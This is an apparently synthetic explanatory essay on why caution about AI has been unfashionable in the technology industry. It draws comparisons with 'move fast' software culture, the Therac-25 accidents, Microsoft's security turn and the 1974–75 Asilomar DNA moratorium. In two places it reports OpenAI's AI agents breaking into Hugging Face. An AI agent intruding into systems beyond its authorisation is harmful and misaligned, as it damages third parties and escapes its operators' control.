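# Why caution about AI has been unfashionable in the technology industry

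## What does it mean to call caution about AI unfashionable?

In the technology industry, people who urge caution about artificial intelligence (AI) have for years risked losing their peers' respect, while people who build quickly have gained it. In October 2025, the hosts of Equity, a podcast from the news site TechCrunch, said that in Silicon Valley it is "not cool to be cautious". Korosec, Ha and Zeff, in *From SB 243 to ChatGPT*, were referring to recent news that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was removing guardrails from its products and that venture capitalists were criticising its rival Anthropic for supporting AI safety regulation.

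The number in the episode's title refers to a California law on companion chatbots, programs that people use for company and conversation. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 13 October, and O'Melveny's *California Continues its Push to Regulate AI* (2025) lists it among several AI bills from that week. Operators must now have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and a chatbot must remind a minor every three hours that it is not human, according to AI Humanist (2025), a newsletter whose writer has colleagues who lobbied for the law. Earlier, in May, a federal court had allowed product liability claims to proceed against Character.AI, whose chatbots had allegedly contributed to a young user's suicide, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). AI Humanist also reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced looser restrictions in the week the law was signed.

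That same week David Sacks, a venture investor then serving as President Trump's AI and crypto czar, attacked Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark on the social network X. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) quotes his charge of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is when a firm or industry shapes rules for its own benefit, for example to burden smaller rivals. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn and also an investor, publicly took Anthropic's side. So the slogan is journalists' summary of a few loud exchanges and shouldn't be treated as a measurement of industry opinion.

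### Conduct, approval and private belief

A social norm is a shared expectation about how to behave, which people uphold through approval and disapproval. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes an influential account by the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, in which people follow a norm because they prefer to conform as long as they hold two beliefs. The first, an empirical expectation, is that other people will follow the norm. The second, a normative expectation, is that other people think one ought to follow it.

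That proviso separates norms from habits. People brush their teeth in the morning whether or not their neighbours do. Likewise, a founder who releases a product early because customers are waiting might do so in any industry, and we don't need a norm to explain his decision. But if he doubts that the product is safe and says nothing because he thinks investors would consider him a coward, he is following a norm.

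What people privately believe is a separate matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 1972 study in which all the landlords interviewed were willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but they guessed that only half of other landlords would be. Social scientists call it pluralistic ignorance when most members of a group privately doubt a norm but wrongly think the others accept it. People often act on these guesses about others. In a 1969 study of discrimination, the main influence on people's behaviour was what they thought society expected of them, rather than what they personally thought right.

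Calling caution "not cool" is a claim about whether people approve of it. A company's release schedule does not settle that, since competition alone could produce the same schedule, and an engineer's private fear does not settle it either. People also adjust their stated motives to fit in with those around them. The encyclopedia notes that people who donate blood or return a lost wallet often offer a selfish reason for it, and an executive could similarly present a safety delay as a matter of product quality. Others may pretend to care about caution. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz worries that people who want a job at Anthropic cite its responsible practices to fit in, and that rival companies then overestimate how much such practices matter to recruits.

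Some opponents of caution have simply thought about it and disagree. Will Rinehart argues against it, without contempt for the cautious, in The Dispatch's *The Four Fault Lines in AI Policy*, from August 2024. He begins with a 1974 result by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, which favours precaution because it keeps later choices open. He replies that delay also deprives people of benefits in the meantime. If advanced AI reduced mortality, he writes, society should be willing to bear even large existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. The obvious objection is that extinction would end all later benefits, whereas delay only postpones them, so the argument depends heavily on how likely the disaster is. Rinehart thinks every specific scenario is unlikely.

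### The movements and the main dates

AI safety is work and advocacy aimed at preventing serious harm from AI systems, including loss of control over them. AI ethics concerns harms such as bias, surveillance and labour abuse, and the people who work on it often don't work on AI safety. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good, and it has funded and staffed much of AI safety. Effective accelerationism (e/acc), an online movement that took its name in 2022, holds that people should speed up technological progress rather than restrain it.

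Not everyone fits one of these labels. Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, accepts that the insiders who warn of disaster are sincere but sees no reason to believe them. He points out that nearly all of the AI safety community also belongs to the Rationalists, a movement that grew up around online forums on how to reason well. He has no more faith in the companies, as his title shows.

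In 2014, Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* took the idea of uncontrollable AI to a wide readership. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, recalls in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he entered the field that year and was working on its risks by 2016. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The following March, an open letter asked developers to stop training their most powerful systems for six months, but they carried on. In 2024, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill to regulate the most advanced models. That December, with Trump elected and Sacks newly appointed, technology leaders were brushing off safety risks on stage, according to Renbarger (2024), in *Top Tech Execs Speak Kindly of Musk & Trump as Techno-Optimism Surges*. The Equity remark followed in October 2025, and in January 2026 Sacks warned that too much "pessimism" could lose America the AI race, as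 Bove (2026) reported in *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’*. In July, OpenAI's own AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI. In September, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Altman and Elon Musk backed him within days, according to the headline of Wheatley (2026), *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. Amodei proposed legislation on 30 November. Three days later, the Los Angeles Times' *The AI backlash has arrived. Silicon Valley refuses to blink* (2026) still described technology leaders as stubbornly insistent on their freedom to shape AI.

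### Four groups with different norms

"Silicon Valley" and "the industry" are loose terms, and much of the disagreement about whether caution is unfashionable comes from people who have met different parts of the industry. In 2024 Rinehart found that people on the West Coast thought about AI mainly in terms of safety, risk and alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), while people in Washington thought about law and regulatory scope. A year later the hosts of the Equity podcast found the West Coast scornful of caution. Both descriptions could be accurate, because Rinehart was drawing on about a dozen meetings with people loosely tied to effective altruism, while the hosts were talking about venture capitalists.

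Academic researchers' standing depends on what other researchers think of them, so a warning that colleagues find speculative can damage it even when no company would lose money.

Staff at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, face different pressures. In *What I saw around the Curve, 2026*, Pariser (2026) reports from a conference in Berkeley that more than 1,300 employees and leaders of the top laboratories signed a letter in 2026 about pacing the development of AI. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a deliberate slowdown, but not to slow development itself. At Anthropic, caution may even help a career. Amodei says that many of the company's recruits joined because of some responsible practice, and that rivals grew more interested in a practice after a few candidates gave it as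 their reason for turning them down. He is describing his own company's appeal, so his account needs checking against the experience of people who work elsewhere.

Founders and investors spend their time on other worries. At a summit in November 2026, they mainly discussed the cost of computing power, according to Newcomer, a venture capital newsletter. Hemant Taneja, who heads the investment firm General Catalyst, urged AI leaders there to talk less about job losses and more about "abundance". In a spot poll at the same event, 80 per cent of respondents said the AI industry was in a bubble. This suggests that pessimism itself carries no stigma among investors, since a prudent investor is expected to have doubts about valuations.

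Government officials are the most openly divided. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that Sacks attributed hostility to AI to a "Doomer Industrial Complex". "Doomer" is a mostly derogatory term for someone who thinks AI may cause catastrophe. The writer Jasmine Sun, in an interview that Qureshi summarises, calls it Silicon Valley's lowest-status label. On the other side, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI. An official who calls for limits may lose support among investors and win votes.

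### Three things that go by the name of caution

On a Sunday in October 2026, a couple of dozen people met for a picnic in a San Francisco park, chosen because it lies between the offices of Anthropic and OpenAI. Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026) describes the conversation. Skye Gunasekaran, who researches how AI agents work together, called safety an engineering problem, though she also favoured international cooperation to slow the AI race. Matthew Khoriaty wanted heavy regulation, with companies liable for harm as if they kept dangerous animals. Elliot Callender, who had spent more than a month protesting outside OpenAI, wanted advanced AI development to stop. An outsider might call all of them cautious, but they were asking for very different things.

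Technical safety research is the least controversial form of caution. Researchers who make a model more reliable, or find a way to inspect its workings, do skilled work that other engineers can admire, and their employer can use the results without anyone's permission. A company can fund a lot of this research and still release its models on schedule.

Slowing a model's development or release hurts the company that does it. Anthropic said in November that it had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Observers disagreed about whether such measures count as caution. In his essay, Amodei asked for a slower pace but called a pause "infeasible and undesirable". The Los Angeles Times quoted both statements in portraying the industry as unrepentant, while Common Dreams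 reported that some safety experts thought the proposals too weak to prevent the most dangerous advances.

Support for regulation attracts the most scorn, because it would bind other people. A firm that delays its own model bears the loss itself, but a firm that asks for a law may be trying to impose costs on its competitors, which makes the charge of regulatory capture plausible enough to repeat. An engineer at a frontier developer can therefore be proud of a paper on model safety but embarrassed when the chief executive endorses a bill. Amodei writes that Anthropic has been accused of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture for studying AI risks, informing the public about them and advocating regulation. Leicht, who writes on AI politics, observes that safety advocates are perhaps the most pro-technology opponents of the "tech right", the politically conservative wing of the industry,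 yet seem to be its main target, so dislike of technology is a poor explanation for the hostility.

### Evidence, and why posts are a poor sample

Outsiders learn most of what they know about attitudes in the industry from reporters, who are drawn to quarrels. Interviewers can find out what people think privately, but often only by agreeing not to name them. Much of the Berkeley conference took place under the Chatham House Rule, which allows listeners to repeat a remark but not to identify the speaker, so readers of Pariser's account have to rely on his judgment of how typical the remarks were. Anonymous surveys come closer to private belief, provided that the people who answer resemble those who don't. There is also one experiment, in which the researchers could vary the conditions themselves. Companies' conduct is harder to fake than talk because it costs money, but their motives are still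 open to dispute. Anthropic announced its six-week delay while preparing to sell shares to the public, and a reputation for care may be worth something to a company in that position.

Much of the mockery appears on social media, which is a bad guide to what most people in the industry think. Ten per cent of users produce over 90 per cent of political content online, according to the University of Bath's *The (not so) funhouse mirror factory* (2026). That figure covers politics in general and may not hold exactly for arguments about AI, but technology executives probably don't all post equally often either. The psychologists Claire Robertson, Kareena del Rosario and Jay Van Bavel argue, in a 2024 article whose abstract appears in beSpacific's *Small fraction of hyperactive social media users generates vast majority of toxic*, that online norms tend to be more extreme than offline ones and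 so create false impressions of what people accept.

Spending, including by safety groups, also distorts view counts as a measure of how popular caution is. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that ControlAI, a British safety group, drew just over 8,000 views for all the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration with an online creator brought 1.6 million.

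Posts that give a false picture of industry norms can still help make that picture true. *Modeling opinion misperception and the emergence of silence in online social system* notes, in reviewing the psychological literature, that people often follow what they think the majority does or approves of, even when they are wrong about the majority. A founder who reads jokes about doomers every day may conclude that his peers share the contempt and keep his own doubts to himself, even if a handful of accounts wrote nearly all of the jokes.

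## Why did software companies come to prize speed?

Software companies had good commercial reasons to hurry long before people joked about AI doomers. A company that runs a website can correct a mistake on its own computers in an afternoon, and visitors get the corrected version when they next load the page. A carmaker that discovers a faulty brake after delivery has to get every car back to a garage. An extra copy of a program costs almost nothing to make, so a software company has no defective stock to write off.

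Being early also brings in users, who then attract more users. Facebook's *Registration Statement on Form S-1* (2012), filed before the company sold shares to the public, describes this effect. Each new member gave other people more to look at and more friends to reach. A large membership also drew advertisers and outside programmers, some of whom built things that made the site more useful. Facebook had 845 million monthly users at the end of 2011, 39 per cent more than a year earlier. A rival with a somewhat better product would still have had to persuade people to leave their friends behind, so a lead of a few months could be worth much more than the revenue earned in that time.

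### A rule for when to release

Suppose a company must choose between releasing a product now and testing it for another month. Ignoring everything but money, it should release now if

G > p × C

where G is the gain from being a month earlier, p is the probability of a fault that the extra month would have caught, and C is the cost of that fault, including the repair.

Suppose a photo-sharing company has a new feature (the figures here are invented). Launching a month early will bring in an extra $200,000. There is a 30 per cent chance of a bug that shows some pictures upside down, which would cost $50,000 in engineers' time and annoyed users. The expected loss is 0.3 × $50,000, or $15,000, so the company should launch. It should launch even if the bug is certain, since $50,000 is still less than $200,000. An engineer who delays this launch to get everything right is costing the company money,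 and colleagues might understandably come to find such people tiresome.

Now suppose the possible bug exposes private photographs to strangers, who can save them. The engineers can fix the bug just as quickly, but they can't get the pictures back. If the harm would cost $100 million and the probability is 1 per cent, the expected loss is $1 million, five times the gain, and the company should wait. Launching early would make sense only if the probability were below 0.2 per cent. Few companies could tell a risk of 1 per cent from a risk of 0.1 per cent by looking at their previous launches, because they would expect dozens of launches without a disaster in either case.

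Whether a launch is profitable also depends on how much of the harm the company bears. If users bear nine-tenths of a $100 million harm, the company's share is $10 million. With a 1% chance of that harm, its expected loss is $100,000, so launching is profitable for the company even though it is a net loss for everyone combined. Legal liability can make the company count the other $90 million.

### How speed became a virtue

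A social norm of speed depends on people admiring speed, which none of this arithmetic requires. In *The Californian Ideology*, Barbrook and Cameron (1995) thought they already saw such approval on the American West Coast. They described a mixture of hippie individualism and free-market economics, held together by faith in information technology. Its free-market version, they wrote, held that government should stay out of the way of entrepreneurs, "the only people cool and courageous enough to take risks".

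The phrase anticipates the TechCrunch podcast's "not cool to be cautious" by thirty years, but it is a caricature by two opponents, Barbrook and Cameron. Barbrook discusses the essay's debt to Marx and Engels in an interview with Schneider, *Polemic Becomes Canon*. He and Cameron objected partly on historical grounds. They pointed out that the Internet depended almost completely on the US government for its first twenty years, and that IBM built its first programmable digital computer only after the Defense Department asked for one. Public money had covered much of the risk that entrepreneurs were now taking credit for.

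Mark Zuckerberg argued for speed in a letter to investors that Facebook included in its 2012 filing. He called the company's approach "the Hacker Way", which meant releasing small changes quickly, seeing what happened and improving them. The letter contains the best-known statement of the norm, "Move fast and break things", which he explained by saying that "if you never break anything, you're probably not moving fast enough". He wrote that most growing companies slow down too much because they fear mistakes more than lost opportunities.

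In that passage Zuckerberg attributes a company's slowness to fear, which goes well beyond saying that bugs are easy to fix. Facebook put all new engineers, including managers who would rarely write code, through a training programme called Bootcamp so that they would share this attitude. Fortune's *Inside Facebook* (2012) describes posters with the slogans all over the campus. Admirers outside the company took up the idea too. Eric Ries, who wrote the influential business book *The Lean Startup*, called the Hacker Way "a 21st-century manifesto for a new way of doing business" in *The Hacker Way* (2012), on his blog Startup Lessons Learned.

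Two years later, at Facebook's developer conference in April 2014, Zuckerberg replaced the motto with "Move fast with stable infra" (short for infrastructure), and the audience laughed, according to the AP. He said that fixing the bugs "was slowing us down", not that the company had been reckless. The complaints had come from outside programmers, whose apps stopped working when Facebook changed the functions they relied on, as BuzzFeed News explained in *Facebook's "Move Fast, Break Things" Era Is Over*. Facebook wanted to attract more of them by offering a dependable service that linked iPhones, Android phones and the web, so it promised to keep its core functions stable for two years and, The Next Web (2014) reported, to fix major bugs within 48 hours. In terms of the rule, C had gone up, because each fault now broke other companies' products as well as Facebook's own. Hoffmann (2014),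 in *Reckoning with a Decade of Breaking Things*, read the change as a renewed commitment to efficiency, which seems right, because Zuckerberg still wanted to move fast and had found that breaking things no longer helped.

### The case for moving fast

Andrew Bosworth, a Facebook executive, later defended the old motto in *Move Fast, Break Things Explained*. He compares a company to a hiker who has reached the top of a hill and must go down into the valley to reach the higher mountains beyond. Facebook was on such a hill when only college students could join. Opening the site to everyone risked driving the students away without attracting anybody else, but the company did it anyway. Bosworth says none of this requires worse products, which is hard to reconcile with the AP's report that engineers sometimes released products that were "not always fully baked". His better argument is that every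 delay deprives customers of something they would have liked to have.

Adam Thierer, a policy researcher then at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, turned that thought into a principle for governments. In *Permissionless Innovation*, Thierer (2014) uses the title phrase to mean that people may generally try out new technologies and business models without asking officials first. He contrasts this with the precautionary principle, under which developers must first prove that an invention will do no harm. His favourite example is the Internet. In 1982 an MIT handbook warned students that sending commercial email over the ARPAnet, the Internet's forerunner, was "both anti-social and illegal". By his account, commercial use remained off limits until 1989, and web browsers, online shops and search engines followed within a few years of the restrictions ending. Nobody in 1982 could have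 listed what the ban was preventing, because those things did not exist yet. Barbrook and Cameron's point about public funding doesn't really weaken this argument, since a government can pay for a network and still be wrong to restrict what people do with it.

The most persuasive part of the case concerns safety. Thierer draws on the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who argued in 1988 that existing hazards go on causing harm while people wait for proof that a remedy is safe. If a new program for checking prescriptions would prevent a hundred deaths a year, about fifty people it could have saved would die during six more months of testing, and nobody would blame the testers. Delay therefore isn't necessarily safer just because the harm from a release would be easier to see.

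Wildavsky was defending trial and error, which works if people survive the error and find out what caused it. Thierer accepts a similar limit. He would let innovation proceed "unless a compelling case can be made" that it will seriously harm society, and in Technology Liberation Front's *Permissionless Innovation* (2016) he grants that many worries about safety, security and privacy are valid. A Manhattan Institute interview on the subject gives the example of a drug with dangerous side effects. The example is awkward because drug regulators discover side effects by making the manufacturer run trials before it may sell the drug, which is the precautionary approach. If a technology could cause a kind of harm that has never happened before, it may be impossible to make a compelling case until after the technology is released.

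Thierer's argument is about law, and it leaves room for caution as a professional habit. He lists social pressure, education and voluntary self-regulation among the better ways to deal with the problems that technology causes. But he also writes of "Chicken Little-ism" and "technopanics", and people who adopted these terms along with the argument could easily have treated a worried colleague as a hysteric. His view had influential supporters in the industry. The website of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, a16z, presented it with the phrase "innovate first, regulate later", and the firm's co-founder later wrote a manifesto for technological optimism.

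### Where software engineers learned caution

Some parts of the software world had learned caution well before Zuckerberg wrote his letter. The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer with radiation. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave massive overdoses to six people, some of whom died. Only 11 of the machines were in use in the United States and Canada, according to Feitelson's lecture slides, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*. The slides trace the accidents to race conditions, which are faults that appear only when events happen in a particular order or at a particular speed. Here the events were the operator's keystrokes, so an ordinary test can easily miss the fault because the tester has to type the right things at the right pace to trigger it.

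Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, warn against blaming the accidents on a software bug alone. The older Therac-20 had the same software error that contributed to two deaths in Tyler, Texas, but it had hardware interlocks, physical safeguards that limited the damage when the software went wrong. Changes that made the Therac-25 more convenient also made it less safe. For instance, operators who made a mistake did not have to re-enter the whole prescription and could confirm existing values by pressing a single key.

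Repairing the machine after each accident did not work either, because each repair addressed only the fault that engineers had found. An overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, led engineers to modify machines in September 1985, including one in Yakima, Washington. That December, a woman treated in Yakima developed a striped reddening on her hip, and the staff went on treating her. Leveson and Turner report that nobody acknowledged the machine had malfunctioned until people understood the later accidents.

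The pressure to do better came mainly from customers. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, was slow to respond, and the machine's users found the problems and forced it to act. Medical physicists began writing standards. The US Food and Drug Administration improved its system for reporting accidents and extended its guidelines to cover software. Leveson and Turner are wary of heavy regulation because they think that overly strict standards can hold back progress, and that a company that has met a standard may feel it has done enough. In *The Therac-25*, a thirty-year retrospective, Leveson still found many hardware engineers placing too much confidence in software.

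Microsoft changed course for more commercial reasons. In 2001 two computer worms, Code Red and Nimda, spread through its products, and some customers began to reconsider using its web server. That autumn the team behind .NET, its new programming platform, stopped development for a time to train its engineers and look for security flaws. On 15 January 2002 Bill Gates wrote to every full-time employee that "Trustworthy Computing" was now the company's highest priority and that, when they had to choose between adding features and fixing security, "we need to choose security". Gates argued that features would be worthless if customers didn't trust the software, and that a flaw in one product damaged the reputation of the whole company. The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) printed the memo under a scornful introduction.

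Observers doubted Gates. In *Users Enthusiastic About Microsoft Security Initiative* (Swoyer, 2002), one analyst said that users had long been complaining loudly while Microsoft patched individual programs and left the underlying design alone. But Microsoft did spend money on the change. According to *Bill Gates M/S (1/15/2002)*, a USENIX conference slide citing the New York Times, 7,000 programmers were to stop development that February for security training. The pause was easier for Microsoft than it would have been for a start-up, because Microsoft already had the users and stood to lose little by shipping a month late.

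The company then turned the memo into the Security Development Lifecycle, a routine that builds security work into every stage of writing a program. For example, engineers ask early on how someone might attack the design, and they use automatic tools to search the code for flaws. Careful people also gained standing. In *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022), a Microsoft director recalls starting out among "superstar" testers whose job was to break into Windows, and feeling that he was on the front lines every day. An anniversary tribute will naturally be flattering, but this one shows a large software company boasting about people who found reasons not to release a product.

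Outside researchers take part in this system through coordinated disclosure. A researcher who finds a security flaw tells the company privately and gives it time to prepare a fix before publishing the details. The company gets a warning before criminals do, and the researcher gets public credit and sometimes money. Microsoft says that over twenty years it examined more than 70,000 possible flaws reported this way and paid more than $40 million in rewards. The arrangement makes finding fault with a product a respectable career, when it could easily look like disloyalty or scaremongering. It also depends on somebody being able to write a patch and on users installing it.

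In all of these cases, including Facebook's change of motto, customers could take their business elsewhere. Visible injury mattered too, but only once people had connected it with the software. That took several accidents with the Therac-25 and happened almost at once with the worms. The evidence on liability is more mixed. Fear of lawsuits gives a company a reason both to prevent accidents and to conceal them, and Leveson and Turner complain that it makes the details of serious engineering mistakes hard to obtain. Gates's memo does not mention lawsuits.

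### Which conditions hold for AI models

The case for speed also applies to much of what AI companies do. If a chatbot writes clumsy prose or misreads a spreadsheet, its developer can adjust the model on its own servers, and every user gets the new version at once. For faults like these, the photo-sharing arithmetic and the point about the drawbacks of delay still hold.

Other conditions hold only partly. Copying a model is cheap, but running it is not, because each answer uses computing power. An early chatbot gains revenue, habitual users and outside developers who build on it, but people can switch to another without leaving their friends behind, so its lead may be worth less than Facebook's was. Developers can change a model quickly, but they often can't repair it the way a programmer repairs a faulty line of code. A model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers, called weights, that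 are adjusted in training, and nobody wrote a line that makes it flatter a user or help a criminal. Further training may suppress such behaviour in the cases the developer tests but leave it in others, which is close to what happened with the Therac-25.

Demanding customers are also a weaker safeguard when the harm falls on someone else. A bank will complain if an AI system it has bought gets its accounts wrong, but it has much less reason to complain if the same model helps a stranger write a computer virus. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the victim was another company, and no update to the agents could undo the break-in. Courts may shift some of these costs back to developers, as the claims against Character.AI could do, but a company can't pay more than everything it owns is worth. If a disaster could cost more than that, even a perfectly enforced liability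 law would leave the company with too little reason to wait.

The conditions fail most clearly when a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download. Doing so lets outside researchers study the model closely and small firms build on it without paying a larger one for access. But the developer can't undo the release. Even if it publishes a safer version and asks everyone to switch, it can't delete the copies that people already have or stop them from training the safeguards away.

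Ordinary open-source software can't be recalled either, and programmers release it every day without much worry. The difference is in what users want. A security hole in a web server usually endangers the person running it, so he has good reason to install the patch. But a person who downloaded an AI model for help with an attack will keep the version that still provides it.

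## Why did molecular biologists accept a pause, and does the comparison with AI hold?

In July 1974, eleven American scientists asked biologists around the world to put off two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining DNA from different organisms. No law required this and nobody had been harmed, but researchers held off until the following February, when about 150 of them met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, and agreed on safety rules for resuming the work. People who want AI developers to slow down often cite this episode because the scientists who asked for the pause led their field and kept their standing in it.

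Molecular biologists could not recall an escaped bacterium, much as a developer cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them. They therefore could not follow the software industry's habit of releasing first and patching later. *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (Cobb, 2025) quotes Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, who warned before the meeting that in this field "accidents are self-replicating and could also be contagious".

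### From one experiment to a moratorium

The dispute began in June 1971, when Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University, attended a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York State. She explained there that she planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a common laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, who taught the course, telephoned Berg to object that escaped bacteria might carry cancer-causing genes into the population. Berg was indignant, but he consulted other colleagues and postponed the experiment that autumn. Fredrickson (1991) tells this story in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* as an interested party, since he later ran the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of medical research in the United States.

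Biologists already disagreed about how much caution was justified. In January 1973, at an earlier Asilomar meeting on tumour viruses, Francis Black of Yale argued that safety measures would slow down cancer research, and that five or ten deaths might be justified by the lives the research would save. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, quotes him and also reports that Berg had his own staff's blood tested around that time. None of them was ill, but all had antibodies to SV40, which showed that the virus had been getting into the people who worked with it.

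The technique became easy after Mertz and a colleague, Ronald Davis, found in 1972 that a certain enzyme cuts DNA so that its ends stick to any other DNA cut in the same way. Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) used the enzyme to join two plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria copy and pass on, each of which made bacteria resistant to a different antibiotic. The combined plasmid worked in *E. coli*. When Boyer described this at a conference in June 1973, the participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the academy turned to Berg. By then strangers were phoning Berg to ask for materials. He told them his worries and found that some hadn't thought about the dangers, according to Distillations' history of the affair, *An Absolute Good?* (2025).

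In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974) asked scientists to join them in "voluntarily deferring" two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside cells. They asked researchers who wanted to put other animal DNA into bacteria only to weigh their plans carefully. The eleven signatories also asked the director of NIH to set up an advisory committee and proposed an international meeting early the next year. They admitted that their concern was about "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and that some worthwhile experiments might never be done.

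So readers of the letter knew which experiments to stop, who would study the danger and roughly when the matter would come up again. They could also see that the signatories were giving something up. Cohen and Boyer had signed, and David Baltimore set aside his plans to use the technique on polio. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls the moratorium "universally observed". That can only be true of laboratories that worked in the open. The Soviet Union had recently begun a secret biological weapons programme, and Cobb writes that members of the Soviet delegation at Asilomar were involved in it.

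### Matching the precautions to the danger

The conference opened on 24 February 1975. James Watson, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, had signed the letter but now called for an end to the moratorium, without the categorical restrictions that one working group had proposed. Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, asked him what had changed in six months. Watson complained that nobody could measure the risks. Joshua Lederberg, another Nobel laureate, feared that the working group's recommendations would end up "crystallizing into legislation". These objections were serious, because scientists who can't estimate a risk can't tell whether a restriction is too strict, and a law is hard to repeal when they learn more.

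The conference's organisers, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), said in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* that scientists should plan containment into every experiment and match its strength as closely as possible to the estimated risk. They described four levels of containment.

| Level of risk | Example | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
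| Low | Putting DNA from a cold-blooded animal such as a frog into bacteria | No sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets |
| Moderate | Putting DNA from animal viruses or mammals into bacteria | Gloves, air pressure that keeps germs in the room, weakened bacteria |
| High | Experiments that could create a severe danger to staff or the public | Airlocks, showers on leaving, treated waste, rigorously tested weakened bacteria |

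Biologists could use this scheme without knowing the probability of a disaster. They only had to judge which experiments were riskier and take stronger precautions with those. Monkey DNA, for example, was riskier than frog DNA because it was more likely to contain hidden viruses that could infect people. The organisers thought existing precautions were insufficient for a few experiments, so they asked scientists to keep deferring work with DNA from highly dangerous germs, with toxin genes, and with more than ten litres of any culture that could make harmful products.

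Brenner was the main advocate of the weakened bacteria. He wanted biologists to breed strains that would die outside the laboratory, rather than rely only on walls and filters. This turned safety into an interesting technical problem, and one group of virus specialists stayed up that night to design a safer virus for carrying genes.

The ranking of experiments still rested on guesswork, some of it by people who knew little about epidemics. Ephraim Anderson, a British expert on intestinal infections, asked the members of one panel to raise their hands if they had handled germs that cause epidemic disease. They sheepishly admitted they had too little experience. On the third evening, lawyers explained who might have to pay if somebody fell ill. Berg later recalled that they "put the fear of God into the audience".

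The organisers wrote through the night and put a statement to the vote shortly before lunch the next day. Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015) describes Watson and Lederberg as the only two voices warning against regulation of risks that nobody could quantify. Slightly more people than that opposed the statement. Fredrickson reports about four raised hands, including Cohen's, and two other scientists later said they had voted against it too. Cohen protested that he couldn't support wording he had not seen.

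### Rules, and a mayor who wanted a say

The next day an NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. The full guidelines followed in June 1976. They set four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and three of biological containment, EK1 to EK3. At EK2, on average, no more than one bacterium in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory. A litre of densely growing *E. coli* can hold about a trillion cells, so spilling it could still leave 10,000 survivors. This helps explain why the scientists also wanted sealed rooms and distrusted large cultures. At EK3, researchers also had to feed the bacteria to animals to check that the bacteria were safe.

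That same month a dispute broke out in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard wanted to build a containment laboratory. Mayor Al Vellucci, who liked to provoke the university, asked whether its scientists were about to realise Dr Frankenstein's dream. After a public hearing that ran until one in the morning, the council voted for its own three-month moratorium. It also appointed a review board of residents, including a nun, an engineer and a community activist. According to Distillations, they visited laboratories, heard more than 100 hours of testimony and staged a debate between two Nobel laureates. Scientists had dreaded what laypeople might do with their research, but the board, given time and access, came to much the same conclusion as the scientists and recommended roughly what NIH already required. The city made the recommendations law.

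Congress alarmed scientists more. By 1978 its members had introduced 16 bills, none of which passed. One, from Senator Edward Kennedy, would have created a national commission with a majority of non-scientists to license laboratories. Kennedy gave up on it after scientists lobbied hard against it.

NIH began to relax its guidelines at the end of 1978, and in January 1980 it moved nearly all experiments to the lowest level of concern. In a letter he drafted in 1978 but never published, Berg noted that more than 250 studies had produced no sign of harm. Biologists had also learned more about *E. coli*. A 1977 conference in Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that there was no serious risk of the standard laboratory strain becoming a dangerous gut pathogen. Fredrickson points out that a working group at Asilomar had already made calculations to that effect, but the debate moved too fast for people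 to absorb them.

Watson concluded that the whole business had been "hopelessly overblown". As far as anyone can tell, he was right about the hazards, but the people deciding in 1974 did not have those 250 studies. His case is stronger against the years of restrictions that followed than against the moratorium, which lasted seven months and did not restrict most biological research.

### The complaint that scientists kept the decision to themselves

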